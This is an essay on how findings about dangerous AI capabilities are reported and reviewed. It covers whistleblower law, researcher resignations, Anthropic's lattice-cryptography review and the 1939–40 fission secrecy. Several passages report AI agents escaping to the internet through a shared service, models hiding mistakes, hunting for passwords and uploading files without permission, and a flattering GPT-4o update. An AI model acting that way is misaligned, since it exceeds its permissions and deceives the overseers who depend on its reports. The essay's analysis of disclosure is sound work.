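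OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the rules that resulted from these events. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to everyday use by staff, and another before public release. The first move matters because staff can then connect the model to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Frontier training now runs without internet access. OpenAI also commits to investigating failures of its safeguards, even if they caused no harm, and to disclosing them where possible and appropriate.

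### Why the company should usually hear first

Only the developer can stop its own unreleased model within seconds. Newspapers and legislators can't stop it at all, and a government would first have to find out which system to ask about.

The company also holds the evidence. To decide whether an agent tried to escape, an investigator needs its logs, its written reasoning and a chance to rerun the test. Many alarming results come from mistakes in the test, which colleagues with access can discover quickly. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators depended on what OpenAI could show them.

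Finally, an internal report reaches few new people. In the previous section's model of delay, it barely raises the rate at which attackers learn of a finding, and it can start the repair immediately. The argument is weaker if the defenders are elsewhere. When a company learns of a flaw in somebody else's software, an internal report won't reach the people who can fix it.

### Where internal reporting breaks down

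Staff can't report a problem until someone notices it. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used a shared service for storing software components as a message board and a route to the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

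Commercial pressure is a problem because safety work takes time and computing power. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A manager who accepts a warning immediately faces delays and expenses that a competitor may avoid.

Early warnings are often only impressions, and a company can override them when test results and user feedback look good. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By the company's later account, some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked fine and users in a trial seemed to like the update, then withdrew it within days.

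Secrecy between teams can also hide warning signs. Companies restrict internal access to protect model weights and training methods from spies and thieves. Anthropic gives its complete Risk Reports to a restricted group of at least 200 employees, and other regular staff get a version with minimal cuts. That is generous by corporate standards, but someone working on one project still may not know that another team has seen the same strange behaviour, and two results that each look like an accident could be alarming together.

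AI companies also have a conflict of interest. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that they "both do the homework and grade the homework". Strict thresholds would help if they were easy to apply, but they aren't. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which at least let outsiders see its reasoning.

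OpenAI's first batch of disclosures under its September procedure suggests how long findings can stay inside a company. The six incidents included models hiding mistakes, looking for passwords they had no permission to use, and uploading files to public websites. The earliest happened the previous October, eleven months before the public heard of it. Some of that delay may have come before anyone noticed the behaviour.

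OpenAI and Anthropic now both give staff a way to raise concerns if their manager is unhelpful. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and an employee who is overruled can go to senior leadership. Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the safety policy anonymously and can choose among recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the choices must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports and prompt notice of any that prove correct and serious for safety.

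However, the Anthropic route deals only with breaches of the policy. It does not cover an employee's concern that the company is taking an unacceptable risk while following the policy.

### The dispute of 2024

Until 2024, some employees who left OpenAI risked losing a great deal of money if they criticised it. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreements banned departing staff from disparaging it for life, and from mentioning the ban. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign.

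Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have existed. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from the ban. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

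Between those events, in June, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four things:

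- not to ban or punish criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate. Companies have since met part of the first two requests. Anthropic, for instance, now promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The fourth request remains the most contentious because it would let employees judge when the other routes had failed.

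### Whom the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly addresses the letter's complaint about unregulated dangers. The Act bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, but is protected even if it is wrong.

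A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to it in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The Act protects the employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors and officers every quarter. The Act does not protect the employee for telling a journalist, an outside researcher or the maintainer of vulnerable software.

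Many people and findings fall outside these rules. The Act defines a covered employee as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which are serious events that developers must report to the state. An engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk while training a model may not qualify, and the definition doesn't mention contractors. The Act also concerns models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it might not cover an equally dangerous model trained with fewer. A new attack on encryption that a model worked out under human supervision would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it might eventually do. An older California law protects employees more broadly, but only if they reasonably suspect that someone has broken a law.

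The European Union's Whistleblower Directive also protects people who report breaches of law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects a wider group than California's Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Anyone it protects can report inside the company or to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office has run a secure tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

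The directive also protects some people who go public. Normally they must first have reported to an authority and waited about three months without appropriate action. They can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent, or that the authority would fail to act or would expose them to retaliation. A dangerous capability isn't a breach in itself, so the employee would have to argue, for example, that the company had failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risk. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but may struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

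US federal law has no whistleblower protection designed for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law has been broken, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. For now, a 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law.

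### The departures of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X: "I resigned from Anthropic today. Neither company is acting responsibly." The post, quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

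By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

A resignation like Coxon's gives attackers nothing to use, because it is about the companies' conduct, not the details of a finding. For the same reason, outsiders can't check how much of the alarm rests on evidence they haven't seen. After resigning, the researcher loses access to any new evidence. The California protections would probably have done little for Coxon, whose job was training models and who addressed the public.

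OpenAI fired three other researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who told NPR that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that speaking up is dangerous, as the researchers predicted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

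### The case against going outside

OpenAI's phrase "breach of trust" describes a real harm. A company can let hundreds of employees read a frank risk assessment only if it expects them to keep it confidential. After a leak, managers have a reason to show the next assessment to fewer people and put less in writing. If they do, staff are more likely to miss the next warning sign. Companies can abuse this argument because it applies equally to reckless and justified leaks. The argument is stronger when internal reporting works than when managers have already ignored a clear report.

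A leak can also spread the dangerous details of a finding. A journalist or a legislator's assistant has no secure place to keep a working exploit or a recipe for a pathogen. An employee can avoid most of this danger by leaving out the method and describing what the model can do, how the company responded and where the evidence is.

Partial information is harder to deal with, because an employee may have seen a frightening result from a model tested without safeguards but not the later tests or the decision to cancel its release. The chance of a mistaken leak also rises with the number of people who see the information, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If 200 people read a risk report and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to leak it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. That chance would be lower if they talked to each other first.

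Managers have more of the facts than staff do, but they also have a larger stake in the answer, so deferring to them doesn't solve the problem. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that staff should first use a confidential process if an adequate one exists, and claimed the freedom to go public only if there isn't one. An employee who isn't sure they have the whole picture also has a reason to prefer a public authority to the press, since an authority can demand the missing evidence from the company.

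## Having outside experts check a finding before release

A company can take a finding seriously and still misjudge it, because its staff may know a lot about AI but little about the field the finding concerns. Outside experts can correct such errors, but each one is also another person who could leak the finding.

### What peer review does

Scientists usually get an outside check through peer review. An author submits a manuscript to a journal or conference, and an editor sends it to a few experts who read it in confidence. They look for mistakes, judge whether the work is new and important, and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Authors don't pick their reviewers and often never learn their names, so reviewers can be blunt.

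Peer review is too slow for an urgent finding. Most reviewers are unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and a decision often takes months. One round of review could therefore use up most of a developer's lead over open-weight models.

Peer review also offers little protection against misuse. Editors pick reviewers for their knowledge, not for how carefully they store files, and the best-qualified person may work for a competitor. Reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is correct, so a paper describing a working attack on a bank's encryption would pass easily. Nobody in the process is responsible for working out whom the paper could harm or for warning them.

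Researchers who can't wait for a journal to review their paper can post it as a preprint, which anyone can read and criticise, or organise a private review. Within a three-year period, researchers used both approaches for work on quantum attacks on lattice cryptography.

### The review of Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic's lattice results came from its tests of what unreleased Claude models can do. On 16 November 2026, the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government, according to Otto. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose website lists 21 members from universities and industry. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their role goes beyond a journal reviewer's to include advising on how to disclose a weakness, communicate with the people it affects, and prepare for the failure of a cryptographic scheme.

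How the reviewers came together is less certain. The fullest account is Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a machine-written summary of another site's report on remarks by Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. According to that summary, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of the Swiss university EPFL started an initiative to connect AI companies with NIST and academics. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then circulated about 26 results.

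Anthropic had its proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The reviewers therefore had less need than usual to search for a wrong step. But a proof checker can't determine whether the attack endangers anyone who uses encryption today. To assess that, the reviewers used AI models to help them improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need against real systems.

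Anthropic published four papers late on 30 November, and CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The most prominent paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, which are used in two NIST standards. ML-KEM helps computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. It would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach.

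### Why an asymptotic result broke no standard in use

The attack's importance is *asymptotic*, meaning that it changes what cryptographers know about how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Such a result doesn't have to make any problem of practical size easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps, and a new one takes 2^900 × n^(log₂ n) steps. The new attack takes at least 2^900 steps for a key of any size, but its work grows much more slowly as n increases.

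| Key size (n) | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack | Faster attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^964 | Old |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 | New, by a factor of about 17 million |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,044 | New, by a factor of 2^3,052 |

The new attack is asymptotically better because it is faster at every key size above about 1,000, but a system with a key size of 256 is no weaker than before.

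Anthropic's attack has a similar problem at practical sizes. CIRG, which called the attack's scale "galactic", estimated that it would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of the two standards.

The design of the standards also limits the attack, which gains its advantage from larger blocks. The standards use lattices made of k blocks, each of size n. Ignoring smaller factors, the attack takes n^(p(k) log n) steps, where p(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, the exponent rises only as fast as log n, so the work grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks instead of enlarging them. ML-KEM, for instance, comes in versions with two, three and four blocks.

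The group didn't declare the standards permanently safe, because it thinks researchers may well improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. It also urged standards bodies to approve a wider variety of schemes.

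Some of Anthropic's results were reassuring. The company found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. Still, Anthropic said the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

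Outsiders could check the group's verdict as soon as the papers were public. One day later, Ryan of Trail of Bits, who isn't a member of the group, agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

### How the review leaked

The review didn't stay private for the full two weeks. On Saturday 28 November, The Guardian reported rumours of major cryptographic findings at AI companies. The next day Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, shared a link on X to the group's website, where the group promised a statement. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to Kanchwala's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. Weis then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the post wasn't an announcement, as Otto reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of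 rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026).

The most alarming rumour, much worse than a galactic attack on lattices, was that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Elon Musk said he had heard it too. On Monday morning Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were examining the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had already told customers that it knew of no specific evidence of an immediate threat. Investors also reacted, and Anthropic's shares rose about 16% that Monday, before the papers came out, according to *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (Novaknown, 2026).

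One leak began when Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had received a briefing, tried to keep the secret by posting only a cryptographic *hash* of the main paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can read the text from it, but anyone who guesses the text can compute its hash and check for a match. Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*.

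Even an expert with partial information gave readers a more alarming picture than the paper supported. Before the paper came out, Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote that two important structured lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though the attack was apparently impractical. After reading the paper, Aaronson added that the computation required also rises exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can remove that obstacle.

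Postponing the release may have given the rumours more time to grow. By Drake's account, Anthropic planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, then moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to Monday. The evidence for these delays is thin, since it is one person's account at third hand. Basis Desk adds that Drake blamed the leaks on carelessness. Drake thought that there were too many reviewers and that they should have used an encrypted messenger such as Signal instead of the workplace chat service Slack. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces the clues partly to researchers who said they had seen the findings and partly to vague posts by company employees.

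The lattice review probably wasn't the only source of the rumours, since Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed on 5 December that they had reported separate, unpublished weaknesses in internet cryptography to the US government.

### Chen's preprint of April 2024

Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, had made a more sweeping claim two and a half years earlier and simply posted it online. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) described a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem of solving a system of linear equations when each answer contains a small random error. Many lattice schemes are secure only if this problem is hard.

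Anthropic's attack works only on lattices with a special structure, but Chen's algorithm would have solved certain approximate problems on every lattice. One is estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a factor of about n^4.5, where n is the number of dimensions. No known quantum algorithm for this came close to Chen's claimed speed. The result would not quite have broken the main lattice schemes, but Aaronson, in *That IACR preprint*, called it "an extremely big deal" if correct.

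Chen posted the paper on 10 April 2024, so specialists everywhere could start checking it at once. That same day, a user named D P asked on NIST's public forum whether the algorithm was valid and how much it threatened existing schemes. Eight days later, on 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen withdrew the main claim that day and admitted to not knowing how to fix the error, in a note that Schneier reproduced in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024).

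### What private review gained and cost

Eight days is less than the two weeks Anthropic's reviewers took, but the two groups had different tasks. Wu and Vidick had to find one decisive error, while Anthropic's reviewers had to estimate the resources needed for an attack that worked in theory, and then agree on what millions of users should do about it.

The private review produced better advice on the day of publication. Users of ML-KEM or ML-DSA could read that the standards were still usable and what precautions to take. Chen's readers waited eight days to learn that the main claim was wrong, and an organisation that abandoned its plans for lattice cryptography in the first week would have wasted the effort.

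The review period may also have improved the findings. According to Drake, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the number of operations the attack requires from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000 before publication, although CIRG's estimate is well above the lower figure. If Drake is right, an immediate release would have made the attack look even weaker than it is.

Chen's readers had an advantage too. They could see the whole paper, so they worried about the right cryptography and could follow the checking as it happened. In November 2026 hardly anyone could see the papers, so people worried about RSA, which the lattice attack doesn't affect.

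Secrecy did little to protect users. Nobody has a quantum computer that could carry out Anthropic's attack, so a criminal couldn't have used a stolen draft. Anthropic could probably have published on 16 November without putting any user at greater risk. The main benefit of waiting was a clearer public explanation.

The case for private review is much stronger if an attack works on an ordinary computer, because criminals could use it during the days that open reviewers spend checking it. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, thinks a company with a practical attack should announce it, withhold the details, and give the world time to switch to safe systems. That would prevent some of the confusion of November 2026. However, Schrottenloher rebuilt Google's withheld quantum circuits within about two months of such an announcement, so withholding the details may not give the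 world much time.

The number of reviewers involves a similar compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of noticing a given error and a 5% chance of leaking. Five reviewers would have a 67% chance of finding the error and a 23% chance of a leak. With twenty reviewers, these rise to 99% and 64%. A small group makes more sense when proofs are machine-checked, because the company needs fewer people to look for mistakes and can ask a handful of experts to judge the danger. It can also agree on a publication date with them before sending the drafts, so that rumours have less time to spread.

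### Assessors who work inside the companies

Anthropic had to find reviewers for one set of lattice results. Developers have also begun to give outside evaluators lasting access, so that the evaluators already know the company's systems when an alarming finding turns up.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. METR can publish its reports, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. A dispute over redactions could still delay a report. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

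*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for studying how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask any of them to delay publication.

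A lot depends on how OpenAI uses its power to redact. Nearly everything an assessor learns about an unreleased model is confidential, possibly including the ability that makes a finding alarming. Assessors could limit the problem by marking every place where the company removed something, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who hopes to see the next model may find it hard to refuse. Some delays are reasonable, such as two weeks to repair a safeguard that the report shows how to get round. A fixed limit on the length of delays would allow time for such repairs but stop the company from repeatedly postponing an embarrassing report.

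The agreed scope also matters, because an assessor whose agreement covers only one kind of test may see a worrying sign outside it and have no right to investigate. People with broad access can come across problems that nobody asked them to look for.

Assessors who specialise in AI behaviour couldn't have told Anthropic whether its lattice attack endangered ML-KEM. A developer whose models make discoveries in several sciences needs reviewers from each of them, and needs to know those reviewers beforehand. According to Drake, the organisers of CIRG want to set up a more formal successor, ideally as an independent nonprofit.

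### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both work on site and see internal records. But Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, because the law gives the regulator its powers. METR can also tell the public what it finds, which bank examiners normally can't do.

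Money can influence reviewers even if nobody at the company intends it to. An evaluator that depends on fees from a few developers risks its income whenever it writes a harsh report. METR has avoided part of this problem by declining payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

The lattice reviewers had different ties. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of CIRG, helped design both standards the group was assessing. Few people understand the schemes as well as their designers, so excluding them would have been foolish, but designers have an interest in hearing that their work is sound. Once Anthropic had published the attack, independent experts such as Ryan could check whether the group had been too lenient. Outsiders can't check this while a finding is secret, so conflicts of interest matter more in a private review that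 doesn't end in publication.

The company also chooses what the reviewers see. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Without this information, reviewers can judge the results they see but can't tell how the company selected those results. According to Otto, CIRG had not explained how it would choose incidents to review.

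Journals choose reviewers better than AI companies do, because an editor makes the choice instead of the author. An independent body could choose reviewers for alarming AI findings. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the body would assign experts whose security it had already checked. A developer could object to a reviewer who worked for a competitor but couldn't pick the replacement. The body would have to learn enough about each finding to choose the right experts, so secrets could leak from it too. It would also hear only about the findings that developers chose to bring to it, unless a law required them to report the rest.

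## Agreements among researchers to hold back: nuclear fission and the AI companies

A company that asks outsiders to review a finding still decides when to publish. If rivals have the same finding, or soon will, one company's silence achieves little unless the others stay silent too. Nuclear physicists tried to agree to withhold their fission results in 1939 and failed, then succeeded a year later.

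### Szilard's campaign of 1939

The physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone discovered how to split uranium. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists thought that the chain reaction he feared would not work and that secrecy had no place in science.

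In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists in Europe had split uranium nuclei with neutrons. The danger depended on how many new neutrons each split, or fission, released. The reaction would die out if each fission caused fewer than one more on average, but if each caused two, the 80th generation alone would split about 10^24 nuclei, roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was unlikely and answered Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

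On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that a bomb might be possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing. Szilard promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about another matter, mentioned working on fission and didn't bring up secrecy. No cable came, and the French concluded that Szilard had abandoned the idea. In mid-March they published that fission releases neutrons.

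The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi was repelled by the idea, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was the crucial figure.

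On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that each author had a dated claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the work would stay secret.

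Joliot's team called the plan "very reasonable" but said it came too late, because an American press release had already described the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that the group had found only a minor kind of neutron, which couldn't sustain a chain reaction. Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

The French refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and the team needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Above all, they could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes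 the refusal to a letter that one group had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. In both accounts, the French thought that someone else had already broken the silence.

Columbia then gave up on withholding results too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany physicists and chemists sent two separate letters to the authorities. Both countries soon had official research programmes.

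### The papers withheld in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its government committee on uranium left any censorship to the physicists. Szilard started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to hold a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work.

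Fermi and Herbert Anderson were meanwhile measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The reactor they had in mind needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, turned out to absorb very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the 1939 papers go ahead, now asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

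In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard replied in a way that implied an official policy of secrecy, though none existed yet, and persuaded Turner to delay the paper.

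On 15 June the *Physical Review* undermined Turner's restraint by publishing the discovery of element 93, now called neptunium, which forms one step before plutonium. Its discoverers, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, hadn't noticed the connection with fission. British scientists were so annoyed that they had their embassy protest, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of US secrecy rules.

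By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had devised a routine for withholding sensitive papers on fission. He chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors proposing that they send it every fission paper before printing. Its members reviewed the papers by mail, approved the harmless ones and restricted the others to a small number of researchers. Journals would eventually print the restricted papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Within weeks the scheme covered all American research on fission.

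The scheme was voluntary and lasted until the government took over the research. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that when Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that winter, it submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* as usual, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

### What the secrecy achieved

The strongest evidence that the secrecy worked is the graphite measurement. Later in 1940, German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also works as a moderator, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

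The historian Mark Walker gives the German mistake less weight. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities such as boron could explain the poor result, but army officials still preferred heavy water because pure graphite looked too expensive. On this view, the Germans lacked money and materials more than information. A published American figure would still have strengthened Hanle's case, so the secrecy probably did some good, but the evidence doesn't show that it prevented a German bomb.

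Delaying Turner's paper seems to have achieved less, because Germany's own experts could follow the same reasoning. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a secret report that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for explosives.

The secrecy also misled allies. Joliot's colleagues escaped to England when France fell, and they and the British went on treating carbon as an unlikely moderator. In the United States, Breit and Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, were so secretive that they probably delayed the American bomb project. Briggs failed to pass on a draft of a 1941 British report that found a bomb was feasible.

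In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed the secrecy. He had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, and he looked through foreign journals for reactions. He found none. Leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether, and Flerov concluded that they must be working on a weapon in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

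Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so the letter may have made little difference. But Flerov's inference shows a weakness in withholding almost everything on a subject, because an expert can see which names and topics have disappeared. If Breit's subcommittee had allowed more papers that seemed harmless, the gap would have been less obvious, though each paper might have contained a clue.

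### Why restraint worked in 1940, and whether it could work for AI

Some of the conditions that helped in 1940 already existed in 1939, but they weren't enough to make the 1939 plan succeed. Very few laboratories could do the key experiments, and in March 1939 only groups in Paris and at Columbia were trying to detect the neutrons from fission. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. In his cable, Weisskopf offered authors dated proof of their discoveries.

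The war and his official position explain why Breit succeeded where the earlier appeal had failed. By June 1940 the French had stopped publishing, the German army was overrunning their country, and sceptics such as Lawrence had changed their minds. Scientists also took an invitation from a National Research Council committee more seriously than a cable from a refugee. AI researchers face different conditions.

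| Condition | Fission research in 1940 | AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make the finding | A handful of university laboratories | Several large companies, and users of open-weight models some months later |
| Who controls publication | A few journal editors | Nobody, since anyone can post a paper or model online |
| Shared reason for restraint | Fear of a German bomb | Concern about several dangers, with no agreement on how serious they are |
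| Reward for waiting | Dated credit and later publication | Usually none |

The reward would be the easiest condition to recreate. A researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of the complete paper, which would later prove who had the result and when. Outsiders identified Anthropic's lattice paper by guessing its title, but a full paper is far harder to guess. A hash wouldn't replace lost income, a problem Szilard recognised when he suggested in 1939 or 1940 that young physicists who held back their papers should receive extra pay.

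### Organisations that hold back by themselves

Some AI safety researchers have studied the fission story for guidance. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about Szilard's efforts. The interview was part of a project by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI.

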